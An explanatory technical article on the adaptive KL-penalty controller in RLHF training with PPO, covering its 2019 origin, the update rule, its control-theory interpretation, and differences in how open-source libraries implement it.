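# The adaptive KL controller in reinforcement learning from human feedback

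## The KL penalty and the problem with a fixed coefficient

The adaptive KL controller is a rule for adjusting the strength of the penalty on a language model for drifting away from its starting point during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the controller as part of an early OpenAI system for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Open-source libraries later copied it.

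RLHF tunes a language model towards responses that people prefer. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual three stages for a summarisation task. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written summaries. Then labellers compare pairs of summaries, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which one a labeller would pick. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. In the last stage, the language model generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

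That last stage uses two copies of the language model. The copy being trained is the policy, π, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The other copy, the reference policy, stays fixed and is used to measure how far the policy has moved. Ziegler and colleagues write the reference policy as ρ, and later authors often write it as π_ref.

Both projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had tested on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO samples a batch of responses, estimates for each token whether the outcome was better or worse than expected, and takes several optimisation steps on the same batch. Because repeated steps on old data can ruin a policy, PPO clips the objective so that moving a token's probability more than about 20 per cent in the favourable direction brings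 no further gain. Clipping restrains each update separately, so small changes can still add up over many updates. The style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million responses in batches of 1,024, or almost 2,000 updates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that without a further penalty, the KL divergence from the starting model, the usual measure of drift, grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

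### Charging for distance, token by token

Each response that the policy generates has one probability under the policy and another under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, averaged over these responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 6 nats, a typical response is about 400 times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that KL is not a true distance in the mathematical sense. Its direction matters. Measured this way round, it is large when the policy often produces text that the reference policy would almost never produce.

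Ziegler and colleagues subtract a multiple of the log-ratio from the reward model's score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the score and β the KL coefficient. Averaged over responses, the subtracted term equals β times the KL divergence.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the code can apply the penalty one token at a time. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) gives an example with the prompt "usually" and the response ", he would". The table shows the example's log-probabilities after one possible training step and the penalty for β = 0.15.

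| Token | log ρ | log π | log (π/ρ) | −β log (π/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | +0.050 |
| he | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | +0.006 |
| would | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | +0.6351 | −0.095 |
| Whole response | −12.1883 | −11.9273 | +0.2610 | −0.039 |

The reward model's score is added only at the last token. If the score is 0.4, the three tokens receive rewards of 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305, for a total of 0.361. (The blog post prints the penalty without its minus sign; the table follows the equation above.) The comma and "he" each receive a small bonus because they have become less likely than they were under the reference policy. The estimated KL for a whole response can be negative for the same reason, and so can the average over a batch, although the true KL divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell,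 2025) shows that this sampling estimate is correct on average but has high variance, so any rule that reacts to measured KL reacts partly to noise.

### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping responses varied. It also keeps the policy close to text where the reward model's scores are valid, which matters because the first comparisons all come from samples of the reference policy. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition. Labellers judged only how positive or descriptive a continuation was, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic.

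The penalty combines an entropy bonus, −β log π, with a second term, +β log ρ, which favours text that is likely under the reference policy. An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that the second term keeps text readable. The researchers trained a policy without the penalty on a mock sentiment reward from a classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. Given three unrelated excerpts from novels, the policy produced the same sample each time: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Another policy, trained with the entropy bonus but without the second term, produced more varied gibberish, full of "instantly" and "Love this ride". Both policies reached a mean score of about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97 per cent chance, according to the classifier, that the text is positive.

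A weak penalty can fail in the same way as a missing one. In the *SALSA* (2024) experiments, PPO worked best at β = 0.2 and ended up producing gibberish at β = 0.01. Yet 0.01 gave the best win rate when the reference policy was replaced with an average of two fine-tuned models, so a coefficient that works in one setup can fail in another.

### How far a given coefficient lets the policy go

For any β, the policy with the highest average penalised reward has a known form:

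π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The optimal policy, π_opt, multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Lambert derives this by rewriting the average penalised reward as a constant minus β times the KL divergence from π to π_opt. That divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two policies are identical. The reward appears in the formula for π_opt only as r/β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

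A toy case, purely an illustration, puts numbers on this. Suppose that the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying by exp(r/β) then shifts the whole bell curve upwards by σ²/β and leaves its width alone. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal width is the squared shift divided by 2σ², which gives

KL = σ²/(2β²)

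| β (with σ = 1) | KL at the optimum, in nats | Gain in mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 22 | 6.7 |
| 0.29 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 |

With a KL coefficient β of 0.15, the optimal policy has a KL of about 22 nats. Limiting the KL to 6 nats requires a β of about 0.29. Doubling the reward scale at a fixed β quadruples the KL, as halving β would.

One way to gauge these distances is to compare them with the KL that results from drawing n responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest reward. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that this KL is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. The bound reaches 6 nats at about 1,100 draws and 22 nats at about 10 billion.

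Real runs depart from the formula, partly because they stop before reaching the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall with a 124-million-parameter model and the mock sentiment reward. Because they knew the reward function, they could estimate the optimal policy directly by sampling many continuations from ρ and reweighting them by exp(r/β). They then plotted reward against KL for this optimum and for policies from PPO. In both cases, reward rose with KL while the text became less natural. After 2 million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL, but more training largely closed the gap. PPO's reward kept rising at higher KL, where estimating the optimum would have taken too many samples to be practical. The final KL of a run of ordinary length therefore depends on the learning process as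 well as on β.

Reward distributions also differ from the toy case, since no reward model is likely to follow a normal curve out to seven standard deviations. Mroueh shows that if the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the gain in mean reward cannot exceed √(2σ²·KL). The toy case reaches this limit exactly, and heavier tails allow a larger gain for the same KL. The σ in the formula should be the spread of rewards among responses to a single prompt, but Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's responses to all prompts together. Some of that variance comes from the prompts, which the policy cannot choose. A cheerful excerpt, for example, tends to get a cheerful continuation. The spread for a single prompt is therefore smaller on average.

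Other projects do not fix the variance. Huang and colleagues only shifted their reward models to a mean score of 0 on human-written summaries. On validation data, the standard deviation was about 1.4 for the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.9 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. In the toy formula, that difference roughly doubles the KL at a given β. At the extreme, *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used coefficients of 5, 50 and 500 because its reward, a negative mean squared error, was so large.

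The KL distance also changes during a run, and it does not always increase. In the experiments in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which used a fixed coefficient of 0.04, KL usually fell during the last half of training, after the policy had collected most of the available reward. Two runs may therefore end with different KL values just because they stopped at different points.

### Same coefficient, different seeds

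Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds "sometimes end up with quite different values" of KL, which made them hard to compare. A policy can gain reward by moving further from the reference policy, so a run that scores higher than another may have used a better method or may simply have moved further. In the toy case, increasing the KL from 6 to 10 nats raises the gain in mean reward from about 3.5 to 4.5 standard deviations with no improvement in method.

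The 2019 paper gave no figures for the spread, but Huang and colleagues later published some. They trained with four seeds at a fixed β of 0.05, and two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached a KL of around 50 and 85 nats. The optimisation had not failed, since both runs earned a higher penalised reward than the others and the toy formula would allow 200 nats at that β. But their summaries were bad, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred them to human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time. The seeds also covered the fine-tuning and reward-model stages, so the reward itself probably varied between runs, and the result does not cleanly replicate the 2019 observation. It does show that the final KL can vary widely under a fixed β.

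Some of the instability comes from noise in the penalty itself. When Amini and colleagues replaced the usual estimate of the KL term's gradient with a lower-variance one, results varied less from run to run.

Holding KL equal is a reasonable way to compare PPO runs, and Gao and colleagues offer some support for it. They trained policies with various KL penalties and graded them with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty. They warned that this result might be sensitive to hyperparameters, and that KL is a poor measure for comparing different optimisation algorithms.

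Ziegler and colleagues instead chose a target KL in advance and used a controller that raises β when the measured KL is above the target and lowers it when it is below.

### The 2017 adaptive penalty

In *Lecture 10*, Lambert traces the idea of adjusting β to meet a target back to the original PPO paper, where Schulman and colleagues presented an adaptive KL penalty as an alternative or addition to clipping. They had a different motive, which was to limit the size of each policy update. They also considered it hard to find a single β that works across different problems, or even within one problem as learning proceeds.

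After each update, Schulman and colleagues computed the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. They halved β if the divergence was below the target divided by 1.5, doubled it if the divergence was above the target times 1.5, and otherwise left it unchanged. They reported that the algorithm was not very sensitive to the numbers 1.5 and 2, and that the initial β hardly mattered because the rule soon corrected it.

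"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared the variants on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping scored 0.82 at its best setting, the adaptive penalty 0.74 and a fixed penalty 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39. The adaptive penalty's lead of 0.02 over the fixed one, across 21 runs, is weak evidence that adapting β helped, and the paper includes the adaptive penalty mainly as a baseline.

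The 2017 penalty would not have solved the 2019 problem, because it measures KL between successive policies. A policy could meet the target at every update and still keep drifting further from the starting model. The targets therefore differ in scale. Schulman and colleagues tried values from 0.003 to 0.03 for a single update, whereas Ziegler and colleagues aimed for several nats over a whole run. The two measures are easy to confuse. Hugging Face's walkthrough of the OpenAI code describes the 2019 controller as acting on the KL between the current policy and the previous one, but the equation in Ziegler and colleagues' paper uses KL(π, ρ), the divergence from the starting model.

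## How the controller updates the coefficient

After each batch of responses, the controller of Ziegler and colleagues compares the measured KL with the target KL and changes β by a small percentage:

e = clip((KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_new = β · (1 + K_β · e)

The error e is the difference between the measured and target KL as a fraction of the target, limited to ±20 per cent. The gain K_β sets how strongly β responds to the error. Ziegler and colleagues used K_β = 0.1, so β can change by at most 2 per cent per update.

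In each iteration of the training loop, the code first averages the log-ratios over the new batch to get the measured KL and applies the penalty at the current β. PPO then takes its optimisation steps, which in the OpenAI runs meant four passes over the batch. Finally, the controller uses the measured KL to set β for the next batch.

Measuring the KL divergence takes almost no extra computation, because the penalty already uses the same log-ratios. The measured value is slightly out of date by the time β changes, because PPO has updated the policy in the meantime.

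For OpenAI's style tasks, Huang and colleagues list a starting β of 0.15 and a target of 6 nats in their Hugging Face walkthrough. A single update from there works out as follows:

| Measured KL | Relative error | After clipping | New β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.1470 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1500 |
| 6.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1515 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1530 |
| 60 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 0.1530 |

The size of the error affects the update only when the KL is between 4.8 and 7.2 nats. Outside that range, β changes by 2 per cent per update, so a KL of 60 nats produces the same change as a KL of 9.

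### The horizon sets the speed per response

OpenAI's code has no variable for the gain. It multiplies β by

1 + e · n_steps / horizon

where n_steps, despite its name, is the number of responses in the batch. Huang and colleagues give the horizon as 10,000. With the paper's batch of 1,024 responses, the gain comes to 1,024/10,000, or about 0.1, which matches the published K_β.

The update rule in the code limits how fast β can change. At a gain of 0.1, doubling β takes at least log 2 / log 1.02 ≈ 35 updates. With 128 responses per update and the same horizon, the gain is 0.0128, so β changes by at most 0.26 per cent per update and takes at least about 271 updates to double. Either way, doubling β takes at least roughly 35,000 responses. In general, doubling β takes at least 3.5 times the horizon in responses, and a tenfold change takes at least 11.5 times the horizon.

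Changing the batch size doesn't affect how fast the controller adjusts β per response, but it does affect how fast β moves relative to the policy. If the batch is cut from 1,024 responses to 128, the policy goes through eight rounds of PPO while β moves only as far as it did in one. If the learning rate stays the same, the policy can drift further before β catches up.

β can at most double over a run of 35,000 responses. Over 2 million responses it can double more than 50 times, so a poor starting value need not matter for long. The 2017 rule of Schulman and colleagues can double β in a single update.

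Some published runs have been short enough for this to matter. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used the same rule with a gain of 0.2 to train GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively. The runs had 50 policy updates. If the controller acted once per update, β started at 0.1 and could not have risen above 0.71 or fallen below 0.013. The researchers tried per-token targets of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 nats, which correspond to about 1, 2.4 and 4.8 nats over a 48-token continuation. Mean sentiment scores over five seeds were 0.546, 0.594 and 0.602, compared with 0.838 when they removed the constraint. Doubling the target from 0.05 to 0.1 changed the score by less than one standard deviation. One possible explanation is that KL stayed well below both targets for much of the run, so β followed the same path in both. The learning curves cannot confirm this because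 they show only reward, sentiment and perplexity (a measure of how unnatural the text looks to a language model).

### Why β stops only at the target

Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a "log-space proportional controller". In control theory, a proportional controller acts in proportion to the current error. What is proportional to the error here is the change in log β:

log β_new = log β + log(1 + K_β · e) ≈ log β + K_β · e

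The approximation is close because K_β · e never exceeds 0.02 in size. Adding up the updates from the start of training gives

log β_t ≈ log β_0 + K_β · (e_0 + e_1 + … + e_(t−1))

The current β therefore reflects the sum of all past errors. Control engineers call this integral control. The rule can also be described as proportional control if one looks at the change in log β rather than log β itself.

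Because β keeps moving as long as there is any error, it can settle only where KL equals the target. A rule that set log β directly from the latest error would settle somewhere else. In the earlier toy case, holding KL at 6 nats requires a β of 0.29. If log β were always log 0.15 plus 0.1 times the unclipped error, KL would settle at about 16 nats, because only a lasting error could keep β above 0.15. The accumulating rule reaches the required β without anyone having to know it in advance.

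Changing β by a percentage also keeps it positive and makes the controller's speed independent of the reward scale. If all rewards are ten times larger, the β needed to hold a given KL is too, but a 2 per cent change in β has the same effect as before, so only the starting value needs adjusting.

### A target compared with a limit

A similar rule comes out of constrained optimisation. Suppose the aim is to maximise reward while keeping KL at or below a limit d. The standard method subtracts λ · (KL − d) from the reward, where λ is a number called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts λ as training proceeds:

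λ_new = max(0, λ + K_I · (KL − d))

Here λ has the same function as β. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) studof this update used simulated robots that had to reach goals while keeping contact with hazards below a limit. The paper points out that the update is integral control, since λ adds up past violations.

The multiplier changes by absolute amounts, while β changes by percentages, so the multiplier is sensitive to the reward scale. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards by ten, the multiplier behaved as though they had divided the controller's settings by ten. To correct for this, they rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient.

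The two rules also differ when KL is low. Under a limit of 6 nats, a policy at 4 nats is acceptable. The multiplier still falls, because an unnecessary penalty reduces reward, but it can stop at zero. If the best policy without a penalty is at 4 nats, the problem is then solved. The adaptive KL controller has no such stopping point. It lowers β by 2 per cent per update at 4 nats and raises it by 2 per cent at 9. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* documentation describes the reduction as "allowing the model to stray further from the reference model".

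In practice the difference is often small, because reward usually rises with distance from the reference model and the policy reaches the boundary under either rule. The difference matters when reward stops rising before the policy gets there. In the *A Long Way to Go* runs, KL usually fell late in training, and an adaptive controller would have weakened the penalty in response, even though there was little reward left to gain. That is useful for comparing runs at equal KL, but it makes less sense if the only goal is to prevent excessive drift.

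### Overshoot at the start

The policy begins as a copy of the reference policy, so the first measured KL is zero and β starts falling at once. It falls at the maximum rate until KL reaches 80 per cent of the target, then more slowly, and rises only after KL passes the target. The penalty is therefore weakest just as KL reaches the level the controller is meant to maintain.

Suppose KL takes 50 updates to reach 4.8 nats. By then β has dropped from 0.15 to about 0.055. If holding KL at 6 nats requires a β of 0.29, as in the toy case, β needs at least 84 more updates to reach it, and the policy can keep drifting away from the reference model for much of that time. β then keeps rising until KL falls back to the target, by which time the penalty may be too strong. Stooke and colleagues saw this pattern in their robots, where the cost and the multiplier both oscillated, with the multiplier a quarter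 of a cycle behind the cost.

The formula shows that KL can overshoot its target, but the size of the overshoot depends on how fast PPO moves the policy, which has to be measured from logged runs. Weights & Biases' *Regression Report*, a public set of training charts, tracks KL and β over about 2,000 updates for OpenAI's original code and for the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, both with small GPT-2 models. The KL axis is marked at 2, 4 and 6 nats, which suggests that average KL stayed below 8 and that any overshoot of the target of 6 was modest.

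The larger GPT-2 XL did worse when Huang and colleagues trained it on the sentiment task, with KL spiking to 17.5 nats in one seed, almost three times the target. They attribute the spikes to PyTorch's version of the Adam optimiser, which makes larger early updates than the TensorFlow version that OpenAI used. The controller did not cause the spikes, but it could do little to counter them because clipping makes β rise no faster at 17.5 nats than at 7.2.

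*PowerGenie* (2026), a system that trains a language model to design power-converter circuits, uses a version without this cap on the error. It multiplies β by exp(α · (KL − KL_target)), so log β changes by α times the error in nats. With α chosen to match the OpenAI rule near a target of 6, a KL of 17.5 would raise β by 21 per cent in one update. Without the cap, a single bad measurement can also change β a lot.

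### Targets the policy never reaches

If KL stays well below the target, β falls towards zero. At a decrease of 2 per cent per update, β drops from 0.15 to about 0.000006 after 500 updates, which effectively removes the penalty. KL may stay this low because the reward has levelled off, the learning rate is too low, or the target is too high for the task.

This is harmless as long as training doesn't push the policy away from the reference model. But if the policy later starts exploiting a flaw in the reward model and KL climbs, β needs about as many updates to recover as it spent falling. Control engineers call this windup, because accumulated past error delays the controller's response to current error. A floor under β limits the damage, and *PowerGenie* includes both a floor and a ceiling. With a floor, however, the controller may stop short of its target.

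### Errors in the measured KL

Random noise in the KL estimate is a fairly mild problem. In the toy case at 6 nats, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 3.5 nats across responses. Averaging over 1,024 responses reduces the error to 0.11 nats, or 2 per cent of the target, which would change β by only about 0.2 per cent. With 128 responses, the error is about 0.3 nats. Errors accumulate in β over many updates, so overestimates and underestimates largely cancel.

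Clipping can upset that balance if the noise is skewed. Suppose most batches give a KL slightly below the true value and a few give one far above it, so that the average is correct. The rule limits the error from the high readings to 20 per cent of the target but counts the error from the low ones in full. β then drifts too low, and the true KL settles above the target.

A consistent bias in the measured KL does more harm. If the target is 6 nats and every measurement is 2 nats too low, the controller will hold the true KL at 8 nats while the logs show it on target.

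In the extreme case, the measured KL is negative. A batch can average below zero by chance, but a persistently negative average usually means that the responses were not sampled from the distribution whose probabilities the code records. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* gives the example of a minimum-length setting, which blocks the end-of-text token until a response is long enough, whatever probability the policy assigns to it. The sampled tokens then don't follow the policy's distribution, so their log-ratios can average below zero.

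A negative KL estimate adds to the reward, and Hugging Face warns that the policy may find this bonus easier to obtain than the real reward. For a measured KL of −3, the controller clips the error to −0.2, the same as for a KL of zero, and lowers β by 2 per cent. This shrinks the false bonus but also weakens the penalty on real drift. β halves about every 34 updates while the estimate stays negative. Changing the gain or target does not correct the estimate, so the remedy is to fix the sampling.

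### PID versions

A standard way to reduce overshoot is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. It combines the current error, the sum of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the Lagrange multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_P · error + K_I · sum of errors + K_D · increase in cost)

The proportional term strengthens the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds its limit and relaxes it as soon as the cost comes back down. The derivative term acts earlier, while the cost is still rising toward the limit. The sum is still needed because without it the cost would settle at a value other than the limit.

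In their experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, integral control alone made the cost oscillate around its limit, and adding a proportional term damped the oscillations. Raising the integral gain K_I also removed the oscillations, but the robot earned less reward because the penalty jumped between extremes. The derivative term prevented overshoot. They smoothed the measurements for the proportional and derivative terms, which would otherwise pass noise directly into the penalty. The results support the general diagnosis that integral control alone tends to oscillate, though a cost limit for robots differs considerably from a KL target for a language model.

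Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, brought PID to the KL coefficient itself. Pixelis is an agent that answers questions about images and videos with tools such as zooming and object tracking. Its controller aims for a KL of 0.15 nats per token, within a corridor of 0.10 to 0.20:

β_new = β · (1 + 0.30 · e + 0.05 · I + 0.10 · (e − e_previous))

Here e is the error, which Zhou divides by the target in practice, and I is the running sum of errors, kept between −5 and 5 to prevent windup. Zhou also smooths the measured KL, keeps β between 0.001 and 100, and omits the last term for the first 100 steps. With these settings, an error of 20 per cent that lasts for 25 steps changes β by about 31 per cent per step, compared with 2 per cent under OpenAI's 2019 rule.

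The three terms also don't act as their names suggest, because Zhou's formula sets the percentage change in β, whereas Stooke and colleagues' sets the penalty itself. The 0.30 term therefore adds up errors over time, as the 2019 rule did. The cumulative effect of the 0.10 term is proportional to the current error, and this is the part that should damp oscillation. The 0.05 term adds up I, which is already a sum of errors. It therefore keeps changing β even when KL is on target, until errors in the opposite direction bring I back to zero, which tends to produce overshoot.

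Zhou nevertheless states that PID gives "quicker settling and lower overshoot" than proportional updates, and reports choosing the gains to keep overshoot below 10 per cent. Over 8,000 updates of test-time training, median KL was about 0.16 and the 95th percentile about 0.19, both inside the corridor. Without KL control, KL rose above 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. During this phase Zhou measured KL against a slowly moving average of the policy, so staying in the corridor does not by itself limit how far the policy drifts from the starting model. Because the experiment compared PID with no control, it gives good reason to control KL in this system but does not test whether the simpler 2019 rule would have done as well.

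## The controller in open-source libraries

In lm-human-preferences, the code OpenAI released with its 2019 paper, the controller is a class of about ten lines named AdaptiveKLController. Its update function takes the current KL and n_steps and adjusts β by the rule above. The surrounding training code determines which KL is passed in and what n_steps counts. Later libraries copied the class almost line for line but wrote their own training code, so a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000 can mean different things in two libraries that cite the same paper.

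OpenAI's release also differs slightly from the paper. The paper's gain of 0.1 corresponds to batches of 1,024 responses. In *Preference learning for ABC music generation*, the independent researcher gwern (2019) adapted the code to generate Irish folk tunes, and the patch preserves the original lines of the launch script. These lines specify 1 million responses in batches of 512, which gives almost 2,000 updates, the same number as in the paper. With a horizon of 10,000, however, the gain is only 0.05, so β could change by at most 1 per cent per update, half the published rate.

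### How each library sets up the controller

TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library, adopted the controller early. Its *Trainer* documentation for version 0.4.1 credits the 2019 paper for the trainer's structure and lists adaptive control as the default, with an initial β of 0.2, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. The *PPO Trainer* page for version 0.11.4 still gives the same values. In a copy of the old trainer's source on Hugging Face, the adap_kl_ctrl setting selects either AdaptiveKLController or FixedKLController. The trainer uses the same conventions as OpenAI for the controller's two inputs. It sums the log-ratios over each response and averages the sums over the batch, and it sets n_steps to the total number of responses (the batch size times the number of parallel processes).

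Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) built trlX to run RLHF on models with 70 billion or more parameters. The PPO settings in trlX's *Configs* include `init_kl_coef`, `target` and `horizon`. They have no default values, and there is no separate switch between fixed and adaptive control.

RL4LMs, the library used for the film-review experiments in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, has a single controller class, KLController. By default the target is None and β stays fixed, but β adapts if the user sets a target. The class has no horizon or n_steps, and its gain is hard-coded.

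TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, has a ConstantKLController and an AdaptiveKLController. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.llm.utils*, the user creates one of these controllers and passes it to the object that generates responses. Without a controller, β stays at that object's default of 0.1.

ByteDance's verl uses the same two class names as TRL and chooses between them with the setting kl_ctrl.type, which must be "fixed" or "adaptive". Its adaptive class is nearly identical to OpenAI's. By default, verl leaves the KL penalty out of the reward, so neither controller has any effect until the user turns the penalty on. A smaller library, LightRFT, also has an AdaptiveKLController based on the 2019 paper.

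| Library | Classes | Choice of fixed or adaptive | Defaults | KL passed to the controller | What n_steps counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lm-human-preferences | AdaptiveKLController | rewards.adaptive_kl | Style tasks: β 0.15, target 6, horizon 10,000 | Sum over each response, averaged over the batch | Responses |
| TRL 0.11.4 | AdaptiveKLController, FixedKLController | adap_kl_ctrl | Adaptive; β 0.2, target 6, horizon 10,000 | Sum over each response, averaged over the batch | Responses |
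| TRL, current | None | Fixed only | β 0.05 | None | Not used |
| trlX | Not named in the settings documentation | No separate switch | None listed | Not documented | Not documented |
| RL4LMs | KLController | Adaptive if target_kl has a value | Fixed; gain 0.1 if adaptive | Supplied by the trainer; the paper's targets are per token | Not used |
| TorchRL | AdaptiveKLController, ConstantKLController | The object passed as kl_scheduler | No controller; β 0.1 | Mean over all token positions, including empty ones | Batches of responses |
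| verl | AdaptiveKLController, FixedKLController | kl_ctrl.type | No KL penalty in the reward | Supplied by the trainer | "Steps", supplied by the trainer |

### How TRL lost its controller

TRL's developers removed the controller in version 0.12.0, when they replaced the trainer that contained it. The replacement had first appeared as an experimental trainer named PPOv2, which the release notes, *v0.9.3 RLOO / PPOv2 Trainer, RM Visualization*, describe as "more aligned with OpenAI's PPO implementation". In the notes for version 0.11.0, the developers marked the old trainer for removal "to provide a consistent API across TRL's trainers". They deleted it in version 0.12.0 and renamed PPOv2 to PPO. Neither set of notes gives a reason related to KL control, so the controller's removal looks like a side effect of the rewrite and is weak evidence that the developers had found adaptive penalties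 inadequate.

PPOv2 lacks OpenAI's controller despite being closer to OpenAI's work, probably because its developers based it on the 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's later summarisation system, which used a fixed β of 0.05. The current edition of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page cites that reproduction as its basis and lists a single coefficient, kl_coef, with a default of 0.05 and no settings for a target or horizon. Lambert records that the "modern rewrite" deleted the controller class and that another training codebase, open-instruct, also uses a constant 0.05.

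Because the new trainer is also named PPOTrainer, "TRL's PPO with default settings" is ambiguous. Before version 0.12.0, β starts at 0.2 and adapts by default, while in the current version it stays at 0.05. Anyone reproducing a result needs the TRL version number as well as the settings the paper lists.

### A target of 6 nats depends on response length

In OpenAI's style tasks, every response had exactly 24 tokens. As Huang and colleagues explain, the policy kept generating up to that length even if it produced an end-of-text token on the way. A target of 6 nats per response was therefore the same setting as 0.25 nats per token. With responses of any other length, the two settings differ:

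| Target | Responses of 24 tokens | Responses of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 nats per response | 0.25 nats per token | 0.006 nats per token |
| 0.25 nats per token | 6 nats per response | 250 nats per response |
| 6 nats per token | 144 nats per response | 6,000 nats per response |

A typical token in the policy's responses is about 28 per cent more likely under the policy than under the reference policy at 0.25 nats per token, but only 0.6 per cent more likely at 0.006 nats. A default of 6 nats per response therefore allows far less change per token in a long answer than in the short continuations OpenAI chose it for.

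Whether a 6-nat target is too strict depends on where the policy changes. A policy could use all 6 nats on a few tokens that decide how an answer begins and otherwise write exactly as the reference policy would. A slight change of style throughout the answer, at 0.05 nats per token, would add up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens, more than eight times the target.

Confusing per-token and per-response targets does more damage. If a user enters a target of 6 in a library that measures KL per token, the policy would have to make its typical token about 400 times as likely as the reference policy does. No useful run will reach that, so β falls towards zero and the penalty disappears. With a per-token target such as 0.1 in TRL 0.11.4, the controller keeps raising β to hold each whole response to 0.1 nats, until the policy can hardly change.

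Response length can also change during training. If a policy drifts by 0.03 nats per token and its responses grow from 200 to 1,000 tokens, its KL per response rises from 6 to 30 nats. TRL's old controller would then raise β at its maximum rate, while a controller based on the per-token average would leave β unchanged. However, extra tokens on which the policy matches the reference policy lower the per-token average. Padding the responses could therefore lower β even if the policy's drift on the other tokens stayed the same.

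One user, gwern, dealt with this problem in a patch. The folk tunes had 256 tokens instead of 24, and gwern raised the target from 6 to 25 nats and lowered the initial β from 0.15 to 0.02. Keeping the original 0.25 nats per token would have required a target of 64 nats. The new target was therefore looser than OpenAI's per response but tighter per token, at about 0.1 nats.

TorchRL averages the KL over a fixed number of positions, 50 by default, and counts any positions after the end of a response as zero. With the default setting, the result is the KL per response divided by 50, regardless of the response's length. OpenAI's target of 6 nats per response is therefore equivalent to a target of 0.12 in TorchRL.

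### Other changes to the measured KL

In TRL 0.11.4, the kl_penalty setting determined how the trainer calculated the penalty. The controller's measure of drift came from the same calculation, so changing the setting also changed the meaning of the target. The option "kl" used the plain log-ratio, "abs" used its absolute value, and "mse" used half its square. For the earlier three-token example ", he would", these give totals of 0.26, 1.01 and 0.26 nats. The "abs" total is almost four times the plain one because the comma and "he" no longer cancel part of the increase on "would". A target of 6 therefore corresponded to a much smaller drift under "abs" than under "kl".

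The fourth option, "full", compared the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position. This avoided the negative values that sampled log-ratios can produce, but it required keeping much larger arrays in memory.

How a library handles sampling temperature also affects the KL it measures. Language models produce a raw score for each possible token, and dividing these scores by a temperature below 1 makes the likeliest tokens more dominant. OpenAI sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and also divided the scores by 0.7 before computing log-probabilities. In an informal test, Huang and colleagues found that without this second division, KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse. Two implementations with the same KL target can therefore keep the policy at different distances from the reference model if only one of them includes this division.

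### The horizon counts different things

In OpenAI's code and TRL 0.11.4, n_steps counts responses, so with a horizon of 10,000, β needs at least about 35,000 responses to double. TorchRL counts batches. If the controller updates after each batch, the same horizon gives a gain of 0.0001, and β takes about 35,000 batches to double. With 1,024 responses per batch, that is 35 million responses, far more than the 2 million in OpenAI's main runs, so the controller would run without errors but β would barely change. Matching OpenAI's speed at that batch size would require a horizon of about 10.

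RL4LMs has the opposite problem with small batches. Its gain is fixed, so β can change by up to 2 per cent per update whatever the batch size. With batches of 64, β could double after about 2,200 responses.

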